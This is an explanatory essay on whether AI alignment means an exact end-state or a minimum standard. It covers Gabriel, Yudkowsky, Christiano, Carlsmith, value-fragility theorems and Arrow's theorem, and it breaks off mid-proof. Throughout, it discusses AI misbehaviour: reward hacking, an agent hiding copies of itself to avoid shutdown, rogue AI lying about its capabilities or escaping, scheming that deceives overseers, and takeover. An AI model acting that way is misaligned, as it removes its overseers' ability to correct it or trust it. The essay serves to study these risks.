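# Should AI alignment be defined as an exact end-state or as a minimum standard to improve on?

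## What can it mean to call an AI system aligned?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people want from them. The problem arises because developers train a modern system to score well on a chosen measure of success, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then learn from testing and use how it behaves in situations that the training did not cover. Researchers who worried about AI far more capable than any human brought the phrase "AI alignment" into use around 2016. Its meaning broadened as companies and university groups applied it to chatbots, image models and other systems. One developer calls a model aligned because it follows instructions and stays polite, while a theorist may reserve the word for systems that share the values humanity would hold after long reflection.

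Under an end-state definition, an AI system is aligned only if it matches a fully specified ideal. The alternative is a minimum standard, where a system is aligned if it meets stated requirements, which people may make stricter later. The choice affects when a developer may call the work done, and whether "more aligned" means anything before anyone knows the ideal.

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing uses of the word "alignment", starts from the word's grammar. Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the term has to say what they want to align and what they want to align it with, which is called the alignment target. A definition that people can apply must also specify how closely the system has to match the target and under what conditions, because a model may behave well on ordinary requests but badly once it has internet access,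 or once its successor is ten times as capable.

### Targets and proxies

An imagined case helps distinguish the definitions. A laboratory builds a research agent, an AI system that makes plans and carries them out. The agent is better than every human expert at medicine, engineering and persuasion. The laboratory's director asks it to end malaria.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an agent could be aligned with, which people tend to confuse. An agent aligned with the director's instructions does what her words ask for, even if the result is perverse, as when the gods granted King Midas's wish. An agent aligned with her intentions does what she meant. Her revealed preferences are those her choices show, so if she has spent ten years funding work on more profitable diseases, an agent that follows them may conclude that malaria hardly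 matters to her. Her ideal preferences are what she would want if she were well informed and reasoned clearly. Her interests are what is good for her, whether she wants it or not. Values include moral principles, her own or her society's, which may forbid what she asks.

Whichever target the laboratory picks, it cannot train on that target directly, so it needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For malaria, an obvious proxy would be the number of recorded cases, which the agent could reduce by curing patients or by closing the clinics that record them. Gabriel cites a small real example in which developers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it kept circling to collect points without ever finishing the race. He adds that even when a proxy is almost right, fully optimising it can be disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

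Three more terms recur throughout the debate. A utility function represents one agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. Optimising power is how strongly a system can push the world towards the outcomes it ranks highest. The malaria agent has a great deal of it, while the CoastRunners agent had almost none outside its game. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept and assist correction, retraining and shutdown. The malaria agent would lack corrigibility if it hid a copy of itself so that nobody could interrupt its work, even if it sincerely aimed to fight malaria.

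### Bars that stop short of shared values

Eliezer Yudkowsky sets the lowest bar for alignment in this literature, though he is among the most pessimistic about meeting it. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit he co-founded, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human or greater ability, to kill everyone. He would still accept a powerful AGI that carries out a "pivotal" engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for provable alignment, a superintelligence that holds exact human values, or certainty that nobody dies. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that a developer who did this could get the risk under five percent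 with only slightly more effort.

The target here is bare survival, regardless of the agent's motives or the developer's method. An agent with a forty percent chance of killing two billion people would pass. But the requirement that the task be pivotal is stricter than it may seem, because Yudkowsky means a task large enough to stop anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. An agent that ended malaria harmlessly but could do nothing greater would not count. He remarks that a sponge is also safe but does not prevent the next laboratory's disaster. In a later edition of the essay, MIRI changed "pivotal act" to "pivotal use" but kept the same standard.

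Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 a definition based on motives, under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared it with a human assistant who does their honest best. Such an assistant may misread an instruction, know too little about the world, or misjudge what the employer likes and still be aligned. Knowing more would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

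If the malaria agent sprays insecticide across a province because it believes the director would approve, and she turns out to hate the idea, the agent is aligned but mistaken on Christiano's definition. If it works flawlessly for years while waiting for a chance to seize the laboratory, it is misaligned. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and thought any sensible definition would allow this, so his definition is not simply a stricter version of Yudkowsky's bar. He also called his own wording extremely imprecise. Nobody has settled what "trying" means for a trained system, and we cannot infer its motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people make that their aim.

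Wei Dai, who has written on AI risk for many years, pressed Christiano on that imprecision. An agent's picture of what people want can be so wrong that nobody would say it is still trying to do what they want, but Dai could not see where that point lay. He suggested measuring alignment as the share of the best physically possible future that the system would bring about if it had unlimited computing power. Christiano objected that this would describe the system under conditions it will never meet, and that it would miss errors caused by an imperfect model of people, which matter a great deal in practice. He thought that no AI will know every relevant fact about human preferences, so everybody who speaks of aligned AI must mean something milder than a system that never makes a morally relevant mistake. He said that no one had yet offered a convincing milder definition, and that there may be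 no binary definition of success.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on the situation of the people who build an AI agent rather than on the agent alone. He is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task. He calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its capabilities or escaping from its computers. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. People have solved the alignment problem, in his sense, if they have avoided loss of control, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, built superintelligent agents, and learned how to safely draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities.

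The laboratory has solved the problem only if it can safely use the agent's full ability against malaria. If it never builds the agent and fights malaria with narrower software, it has avoided the problem. If it builds the agent but can trust it only with mathematics in a sealed room, it has handled the problem. Carlsmith counts either outcome as a victory if the benefits arrive some other way, and as a "costly non-failure" if they do not.

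Under Carlsmith's definition, some unwelcome cases count as solved. The definition requires access to the benefits, not their use, so a laboratory that could end malaria but chooses not to still qualifies. It also doesn't count as a loss of control when humans voluntarily hand over power, or when an AI general carries out a conquest on a dictator's orders. Unlike Christiano, Carlsmith leaves the agent's motives open. If restrictions on what the agent can do keep it safe while it works at full ability, the laboratory has succeeded, regardless of what the agent would do without them.

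### Stricter standards

Carlsmith compares his definition with several that are harder to meet. His use of "solve" doesn't require meeting any of them, even a modest one that covers only the near future.

| Standard | What it requires | What it would take in the malaria case |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety | No loss of control in roughly the first decades after the first superintelligences | Rival laboratories' agents stay under control too |
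| Safety at all scales | The ability to go on safely to the most powerful agents that mature science allows | The laboratory can safely build every successor, however capable |
| Fully competitive safety | The same, while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals | Safety work costs the laboratory almost no time or money |
| Permanent safety | Lasting security against loss of control | No agent, anywhere, ever takes over |
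| Complete alignment | AIs that fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection | The agent's values are right even where nobody limits or corrects it |

"Solving" the problem in the near-term row's sense guarantees little about the wider world. One laboratory could solve it on the day a rogue AI escapes from another, or have too little power to do anything about the escape. Carlsmith accepts this because he wants to separate aligning a system from what people then do with it. He argues that humans should not try to plan now for the most powerful agents possible, since minimal superintelligences could help with that later. If those systems reported that they could see no safe way to go further, humans working alone would hardly have done better. He replaces full competitiveness with a weaker condition, that safety must not put developers at so great a disadvantage against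 their actual rivals that loss of control results. Requiring permanent safety seems to him an attempt to control the future too tightly.

Complete alignment is a different demand because it concerns the AI's values as well as what happens to people. The usual argument for it assumes that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence. It also assumes value fragility, the claim that strong optimisation of slightly wrong values destroys most of what people value. Carlsmith does not assume either, but he does require that some superintelligent AIs, given the options they actually have, choose to help make the next generation safe. Researchers call this being in a "basin of corrigibility", and it resembles what the alignment researcher Jan Leike requires of a "sufficiently aligned" system.

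Complete alignment does not guarantee corrigibility. Christiano pointed out that an AI which effectively optimised a person's long-term values would probably take power away from that person in the short term, to expand faster and keep them safer. He called such a system aligned but not corrigible. For example, the malaria agent might lock the director out of her own laboratory for reasons she would endorse if she thought about them for long enough.

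### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the best-known attempt to say what a completely aligned system would aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced it as a goal for what Yudkowsky then called Friendly AI, and began with an example. A man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Someone who gave him box A would be obeying him without helping him.

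CEV extends this from one man and one fact to all people and all facts. The AI is to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, so that they dropped plans whose flaws they would otherwise have noticed only later. It should also assume that people are closer to who they wish to be. If Fred intends to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing, the extrapolated Fred rejects the plan. Finally, the AI should assume that people mature together, since nobody forms their values in isolation.

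The word "coherent" refers to how the system handles disagreement among these extrapolated people. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and clear their preferences were rather than hold a majority vote, so a weak and confused preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic to read, he thought a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

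Under CEV, the malaria agent serves humanity rather than the director alone. If nearly everyone would, on full reflection, want malaria gone, then an agent aligned with CEV works to end it even after the director changes her mind for the sake of a drug contract. Neither perfect obedience to her nor perfect service to her own reflective values is enough any longer. It is less clear which methods the agent could use. It could exterminate the mosquito species that carry the parasite, but a tenth of humanity might have a settled objection to that while the rest had only a vague preference for it. In that case the objection might prevail, and the agent would have to find another way.

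Many disagreements may never resolve. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, says the AI should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes do not cohere, as with pizza toppings. If those wishes cohered on nothing, not even on staying alive, the entry advises suspecting the method of extrapolation. Social choice theory studies the separate question of whether many people's values can combine into one target at all.

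CEV is an end-state target, but its advocates do not propose it as a test for the next system. Arbital presents it as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence if its builders trust their ability to align it on a very complicated target, and as far too hard for a first attempt. Even "know more" is a value-laden phrase that somebody would have to teach the machine. On this view, the first AGI should carry out limited tasks, and a project's members might agree on CEV for their second. The same writer proposed both the lowest bar, which defines what would count as survival on the first critical attempt, and the highest target, which describes what a superintelligence should do once people can aim it precisely.

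### Minimalist, maximalist and rival ideals

Gabriel draws a related contrast in moral and political philosophy between minimalist and maximalist value alignment. The minimalist kind means "tethering artificial intelligence to some plausible schema of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes", while the maximalist kind means "aligning artificial intelligence with the correct or best scheme of human values" across a society or the whole world. He accepts the minimalists' starting point that optimising exclusively for almost any metric could turn out badly for people. But he thinks "fully aligned AI" may eventually require more, because a safe and reliable system can still fall far short of what is best or what people truly desire.

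An AI agent that cures malaria patients, respects consent and stays within the law would satisfy a minimalist. A maximalist would also ask whether malaria was the right priority and whether the cure reached people in a just order. Gabriel's distinction concerns how much of human value the target includes, so it only partly matches the choice between a minimum standard and an end state. A minimum standard also comes with the expectation that somebody will revise it, whereas a minimalist could fix one plausible scheme of values and never change it.

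Jha and colleagues dispute that there is a single scale of alignment from lax to strict, though all of these definitions can be read as points on one. They find three ideals behind the word. Task Reliability is about whether a system does what its developers want, judged by behaviour they can measure locally. Social Judiciousness is about whether a system creates or worsens undesirable social trends where people actually use it, so alignment applies to the deployed system together with its surroundings, not the model alone. Takeover Avoidance is about whether future, very capable AIs would have goals that lead them to optimise for effects people do not want.

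Progress on one ideal can set back another. Language models tend to state invented facts with confidence, which is called hallucination. If the malaria agent stops inventing drug trials, it becomes a better researcher and spreads less medical misinformation, so both its reliability and its social judgement improve. Jha and colleagues argue that somebody worried about takeover may still object unless the improvement comes with specific countermeasures, because a system with a more accurate picture of its situation can also better deceive its overseers if it has hidden aims. A system can also be reliable without showing good social judgement. For example, a recommender system may raise click rates exactly as its developers intended and leave its users addicted or polarised.

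Jha and colleagues consider the reply that the ideals mostly support one another in practice, and they concede part of it. Filtering the training data, for instance, can reduce both social harms and takeover risk with little loss of ability. Their conceptual argument shows that the ideals can conflict, and its hallucination example depends on an agent that has something to hide. They say experiments have yet to establish how often work that reduces hallucination also strengthens the abilities a scheming system would need.

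## Why do some hold that only exactly right values are safe?

The argument for requiring exactly right values is that an AI with nearly right values would not produce a nearly ideal world. Hardly anyone would ask for complete alignment if they expected that it would.

1. A superintelligence will push the world as far as it can towards the outcomes it ranks highest.
2. Once it is running, nobody will be able to contain or correct it.
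3. Its values will differ at least slightly from those people would endorse on full reflection.
4. Value is fragile, so strong optimisation of slightly wrong values destroys most of what people care about.
5. The future it produces will therefore be nearly worthless to people.

If a superintelligence optimises without limit and cannot be corrected, and if value is fragile, then the only way to avoid a near-total loss is to get the superintelligence's values exactly right. This argument leads to defining alignment as an exact end-state. Most of the formal work concerns fragility, because that premise implies that even a small error in values causes a near-total loss.

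### Yudkowsky's case for fragility

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morality reliably and in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks such a civilisation will come about only if something with human values steers towards it.

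His examples are minds that have nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing, so it replays a single superb experience forever. Another pursues the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. He also imagines an unconscious agent that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he does not know whether that is possible.

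Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not find the endless replay pointless, because the human dislike of repetition is a quirk of evolution. In his view, most possible agents that maximise a utility function would explore only as long as exploring was likely to turn up something better, then repeat the best thing they had found without seeing this as a problem.

He has also compared values to a telephone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect a caller to someone 90 percent similar to the person they wanted.

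The examples support a weaker claim than the slogan. Yudkowsky writes that some single errors would destroy all value and others would not, and elsewhere he has described Friendly AI as something like a threshold to clear. Each of the imagined minds lacks a whole dimension of value. When he retold the boredom story, he greatly reduced the boredom instead of removing it. The essay gives no reason to think that an AI that minded repetition five percent less than people do would ruin the future. It mostly illustrates the claim, and he says that the full defence is spread across three-quarters of his earlier posts. Later researchers have tried to prove parts of the claim.

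### Leaving out something people care about

Economists know a version of the problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models how this happens. It describes the world as a list of attributes, and more of any attribute is better for the human. The human gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the robot cannot raise them all at once because resources are limited.

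They prove that if the robot settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so it cannot have been at its maximum.

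Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute a 5, for a total of 20. If the designers can measure only revenue and engagement, the system will raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, the lowest value allowed, for a total of about 14.1. A site that began with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6 for each of the others would drop from a total of 18 to about 14.1, even though both of its measured attributes more than doubled.

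Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the world arbitrarily bad. The first, which they call compactness, is roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth agrees that maximising proxies often goes wrong but does not think this theorem explains why. The theorem predicts disaster only if the floors are low, and they may not be. In his example, people value the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), which are limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with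 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He maps the same values onto a scale between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The theorem no longer applies, but the optimiser still gives up all the beauty for happiness.

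Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. His example is a university department that counts publications. It might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

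These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but they support a weaker conclusion. Minimal Balance would hold even if the state the optimiser ranks highest were 99 percent as good as the best one. Actual Balance implies a future worse than the present, but not necessarily one that is nearly worthless. Neth adds that all these results concern the long run and do not establish how soon things would go wrong. They also cover only proxies that leave something out, whereas a proxy might include everything people care about but combine it using the wrong formula.

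### Passing a strict test with one wrong value

A laboratory might hope to do better by testing an agent's values directly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* whether an agent could still be disastrous if researchers could guarantee that its values agree with human values almost everywhere.

They define an optimiser as a rule that takes an amount of optimising power, a value function and a starting probability for each state of the world, and returns new probabilities. With no power, the probabilities don't change. More power never lowers the expected value under that function. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose value is arbitrarily close to the highest available. Many procedures fit this description, including one that jumps straight to the best state.

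An agent's value function is catastrophic if, for every such optimiser and every starting distribution, expected human value falls to the lowest level in the world as power grows. In a partial catastrophe, human value ends at or below a chosen level, η.

In the paper's simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, N, and humans and the agent each score every state from 0 to 1. An agent passes the test if its scores differ from the human scores in at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if people do not value every state equally and give no state a perfect 1, a catastrophic agent can pass if and only if β is at least 1/N, the share that a single state makes up. The agent in the proof uses the human scores but gives a 1 to the state that humans score lowest. Excluding it requires a β below 1/N, which also excludes every agent whose scores differ from the human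 scores in even one state.

The test can tolerate more errors when more states are perfect. Suppose people give P states a perfect score of 1 and use at least three different scores overall. By Theorem 4.2, a catastrophic agent can then pass only if β is at least (P + 1)/N, because it has to lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise the score of the worst one. In a world of 1,000 states with 299 perfect ones, the test could tolerate errors in fewer than 30 percent of all states without passing a catastrophic agent.

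Cross and colleagues illustrate the first theorem with two trains approaching a junction. An agent controls two switches, so there are four possible outcomes. People give 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only the second turning, 0.4 to only the first turning, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The agent gives the same scores except for the crash, which it scores 1.0.

How much harm this does depends on how hard the agent optimises. A Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × the agent's score for it), where k is optimising power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the results are as follows.

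| Optimising power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent's scores were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The faulty agent does about as well as chance at power 1 and crashes the trains almost every time at power 50, even though its values are the same. The argument for exactness therefore depends on the premise about limitless optimisation as well as the one about fragility.

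The definition of catastrophe is strict, so it excludes some serious failures. If people scored the straight route at 1.0, an agent that misjudged only the value of the crash would rank the crash and the straight route equally. A Boltzmann optimiser with enough power would then crash the trains half the time. Its values would still not count as catastrophic, because another optimiser with the same values might always send the trains straight on.

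### Optimising less

Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. At the junction, a quantilizer that samples from the top half chooses between the crash and the straight route, for an expected human value of 0.45. That is far better than 0.006, but slightly worse than setting the switches at random. Sampling from the top three-quarters gives 0.53, which beats random switching.

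Four outcomes are too few to show the method at its best. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. If the agent badly overrates only one of them, a full optimiser chooses it every time, while a quantilizer that samples from the top one percent chooses it about once in 10,500 attempts. In general, the chance of choosing a wrongly scored setting is at most the share of settings that are wrongly scored divided by the share the quantilizer samples from. If a tenth of a percent of settings are wrongly scored, this quantilizer could choose one of them up to 10 percent of the time. If one percent are, it could choose one every time. So a quantilizer can work with an inexact proxy, as long as the proxy is fairly accurate.

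### Continuous worlds and wrong trade-offs

The problem remains in a more realistic world. Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, described by a fixed number of quantities between 0 and 1, with value functions that have no jumps. Their test now ignores any disagreement smaller than a tolerance, α, and requires larger disagreements to have a probability below β when researchers sample states at random. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic agent can pass however small α and β are. Its scores nearly match the human scores except in a thin spike at the worst state in the world, and the spike can be thin enough that random sampling almost always misses it.

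Testing that worst state directly helps a little. If there is only one worst state and the researchers check it exactly, no agent that passes will be fully catastrophic. But an agent that leads to a state nearly as bad can still pass.

Another of their models again treats value as a list of attributes. This time the agent cares about every attribute that people care about and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off at different rates than people do. A state is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. When the set of possible worlds is bounded, some such agent can drive human value down to a level η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It may still serve as many meals as possible with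 no customer satisfaction, since that state is on the frontier.

The size of the loss depends heavily on what is possible. Suppose people value 2a + b while the agent values a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 10, the agent produces only b, and people get 10 when they could have had 20. If instead the squares of a and b can add up to at most 100, the agent chooses a mixture worth about 17.9 to people, out of a possible 22.4. People lose half of the achievable value in the first case and a fifth in the second, although the error in the agent's values is the same. Cross and colleagues say that a full catastrophe of this kind needs an unusual set of possible worlds, and that a set which allows no partial catastrophe is just as unusual.

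### What the proofs leave open

These theorems show that an agent can pass a demanding test and still be catastrophic, but not that training would produce such an agent. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the spiked value function as not particularly natural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, one would have to specify how likely training is to produce each possible value function. One could assume that simpler functions are more likely, but the answer would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

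Random errors would give a different result from the carefully placed ones in the proofs. In the example of the junction with 20 switches, suppose people score no setting above 0.9, but training gives one percent of the settings, chosen at random, a random score between 0 and 1. The agent then scores roughly 1,000 of these wrong settings above 0.9. With enough power it will choose one of them, because it scores every other setting at 0.9 or below. Since the errors are random, the setting it chooses is, on average, as good as a typical one. That result is mediocre if good settings are common, but close to worthless if they are very rare, as Yudkowsky believes good futures are. The degree of fragility therefore depends partly on how rare good outcomes are, which the theorems do not establish.

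"Slightly wrong" can also mean something much less dangerous. Suppose the agent's score for every state is within 0.05 of the human score. It may overrate its favourite state by 0.05 and underrate the best one by 0.05, so its choice can be at most 0.10 worse by the human score, however powerful it becomes. A forum post, *On the fragility of values*, contains a similar argument about an agent that maximises human utility plus some other function. As long as one unit of utility is small by human standards, the post concludes, a world run by this agent will be good. On this view, the fragility lies in defining values, and they are fairly robust once somebody has fully spelled them out.

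That seems right about the mathematics, but it helps little in practice. The agent at the junction had three of its four scores exactly right and the fourth as wrong as it could be. Developers can test a sample of situations, but a good average over the sample does not limit the worst error outside it. The argument does show that safety in this model requires limiting the largest error rather than eliminating all error. Such a limit could in principle be a minimum standard.

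A reply in the same forum discussion pointed out that things nobody is trying to maximise can still exist in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does today. This is a fair point about by-products, but it doesn't show that things would survive if they compete with the agent's aims for the same resources, as they do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### Doubts about the other premises

Carlsmith has raised doubts about each step of the argument without claiming to refute it. The picture of limitless optimisation usually assumes that a superintelligence maximises a utility function, cares only about outcomes, looks indefinitely far ahead and always wants more resources. He thinks these assumptions need separate support. An AI might instead care partly about obeying certain rules or finishing today's task. It might also get 99 percent of what it wants from a small share of the available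 resources and have little use for the rest.

He also thinks that the stock example of misalignment, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, has distorted the discussion. That AI's values are so unlike human ones that even mild optimisation would leave little that people care about. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three is much harder to judge. It might act much as people would wish across a wide range of situations, and he regards it as an open question how extreme the optimisation must be before its actions diverge from what people want.

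Carlsmith separates two claims that people often conflate: that slightly different values lead to very different futures when a powerful agent optimises for them, and that minds with slightly different starting points end up with different values after reflection. If the second claim is false, many starting points could lead to the same values, and developers would only have to begin somewhere in the right region. If both are true, the problem also applies to humans. People differ slightly from one another, so each person should expect to find somebody else's ideal future nearly worthless. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify the exact values of humanity as a whole.

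The models also depend heavily on the premise that nobody can correct the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy need not be harmful if people can keep replacing it. In one version, the robot leaves every attribute the proxy doesn't mention unchanged, and people regularly give it a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most and least. Under the same compactness assumption, plus some conditions on the shape of the functions, the world then converges on the best achievable state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that people who could do that would hardly need proxies. He prefers to stop the optimiser when things get worse and try a better proxy. That only requires people to notice the decline and the AI to let them switch it off, though neither is certain.

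Carlsmith adds that fragility matters less to the case for expecting an AI takeover than people often suppose. If a superintelligence could take over very easily, it might do so for a small gain, even if it expected a world run by humans to be 99 percent as good by its own standards. Christiano pointed out that an AI with exactly the right values might also take control. Fragility therefore mainly concerns how good the future would be after a takeover.

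### Sharing power

The argument also assumes that one set of values decides the whole future. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AIs would not need exactly right values if many people and AIs shared power. People already live alongside others whose values differ from their own, and they get much of what they want through trade and compromise. If humans kept property, legal rights and something to offer, they could deal with AIs in the same way, and an AI would only have to be a tolerable trading partner.

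Neth's account of omitted attributes gives some support to this. He compares attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. Only those left unrepresented get nothing. By the same reasoning, people who remain represented would keep at least some of what they value. How much they keep depends on whether fulfilling human values takes most of the universe or whether a small part would largely suffice.

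Barnett's argument is weakest on whether humans would keep their share. Carlsmith considers the case where they do not, and has yet to find a convincing reason why having many AIs in charge would help. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, several might divide it between paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, and people would be no better off. He suspects there may be something valuable in how different agents have to accommodate one another, but says nobody has explained it clearly. Barnett's lower standard for an AI's values therefore depends on institutions good enough to protect people from far more capable partners.

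Carlsmith points out that value is less fragile if an agent cares even a little about how things go by other agents' standards, since its optimisation then takes their values into account. Fragility also affects how an AI sees human values. An AI whose values differ slightly from ours might see a future run by humans as nearly worthless and fight to prevent it, so people have a reason to make credible promises to give its interests some weight.

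In forum debates over whether "good-enough" alignment would be safe, much depends on whether a superintelligence could be made to optimise less. Carlsmith notes that this can sound odd, because a less optimised world seems by definition worse. Another participant suggested that an agent might instead optimise as hard as it likes for a world in which others keep their autonomy, and that many agents with different values could cooperate to maintain such a world. The participant was unsure whether the agents would still respect autonomy after reflection. They would also need to understand autonomy roughly as people do, and developers would find that as hard to test for as any other value.

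## Can many people's values be combined into one exact target?

Aligning a system exactly with one person would require that person's utility function. Aligning it exactly with humanity would also require a social welfare function, which is economists' term for a rule that combines everybody's preferences into one ranking of outcomes. Without such a rule, nobody can say which of two futures the ideal system would choose when people disagree, so a real system has no exact target to match. Coherent extrapolated volition would also need one for any disagreements that remain after reflection.

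### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for step-by-step instructions on picking a lock. The assistant can comply (A), comply with warnings (B) or refuse (C). Society consists of three groups of equal size.

- The permissive group ranks the responses ABC. It wants people to get what they ask for, and would rather put up with warnings than a refusal.
- The cautious group ranks them BCA. It likes warnings best and thinks that bare instructions are the worst response.
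- The strict group ranks them CAB. It wants a refusal, and it regards warnings as a fig leaf that lets the company look responsible while handing over the instructions anyway.

If people vote on the responses two at a time, A beats B with the votes of the permissive and strict groups, and B beats C with the votes of the permissive and cautious groups. But C beats A, because the cautious and strict groups prefer refusal to plain compliance. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each group's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces the subject with the same three rankings.

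An assistant that followed the majority would have no best response. Holding the votes in a fixed order would produce a winner, but whoever chose the order would also choose the winner. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, A is the final winner, and if C faces A first, B is.

The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces a ranking without cycles if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that every voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. A line from permissive to strict does not work here because the strict group ranks the middle option last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no other arrangement of the three options works either. If the strict group ranked the responses CBA instead,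 warnings would beat both alternatives and there would be no cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. In 1951 he set out conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet, which later writers restated as the five below. For each condition, some rule breaks it but meets the other four.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
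|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings | Majority voting, used only by an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on every pair of options, whatever people's preferences |
| Weak Pareto | If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking | A ranking that somebody fixed in advance, whatever people want |
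| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail | One person's ranking becomes everybody's |

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, and a finite number of people greater than one, no rule satisfies all five.

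The independence condition is the least obvious. In a Borda count with three options, each group gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. The lock-picking responses tie at three points each. If the permissive group comes to prefer refusal to warnings, its ranking becomes ACB, and refusal rises to four points while plain compliance stays at three. Refusal now beats plain compliance, although no group has changed its mind about which of those two is better.

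The proof sketch reuses the lock-picking rankings. A set of people is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the social ranking does too. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive set of two or more people can be split into two groups. Suppose one group ranks the options ABC, the other ranks them BCA, and everyone outside the set ranks them CAB. Both groups prefer B to C, so society must rank B above C.

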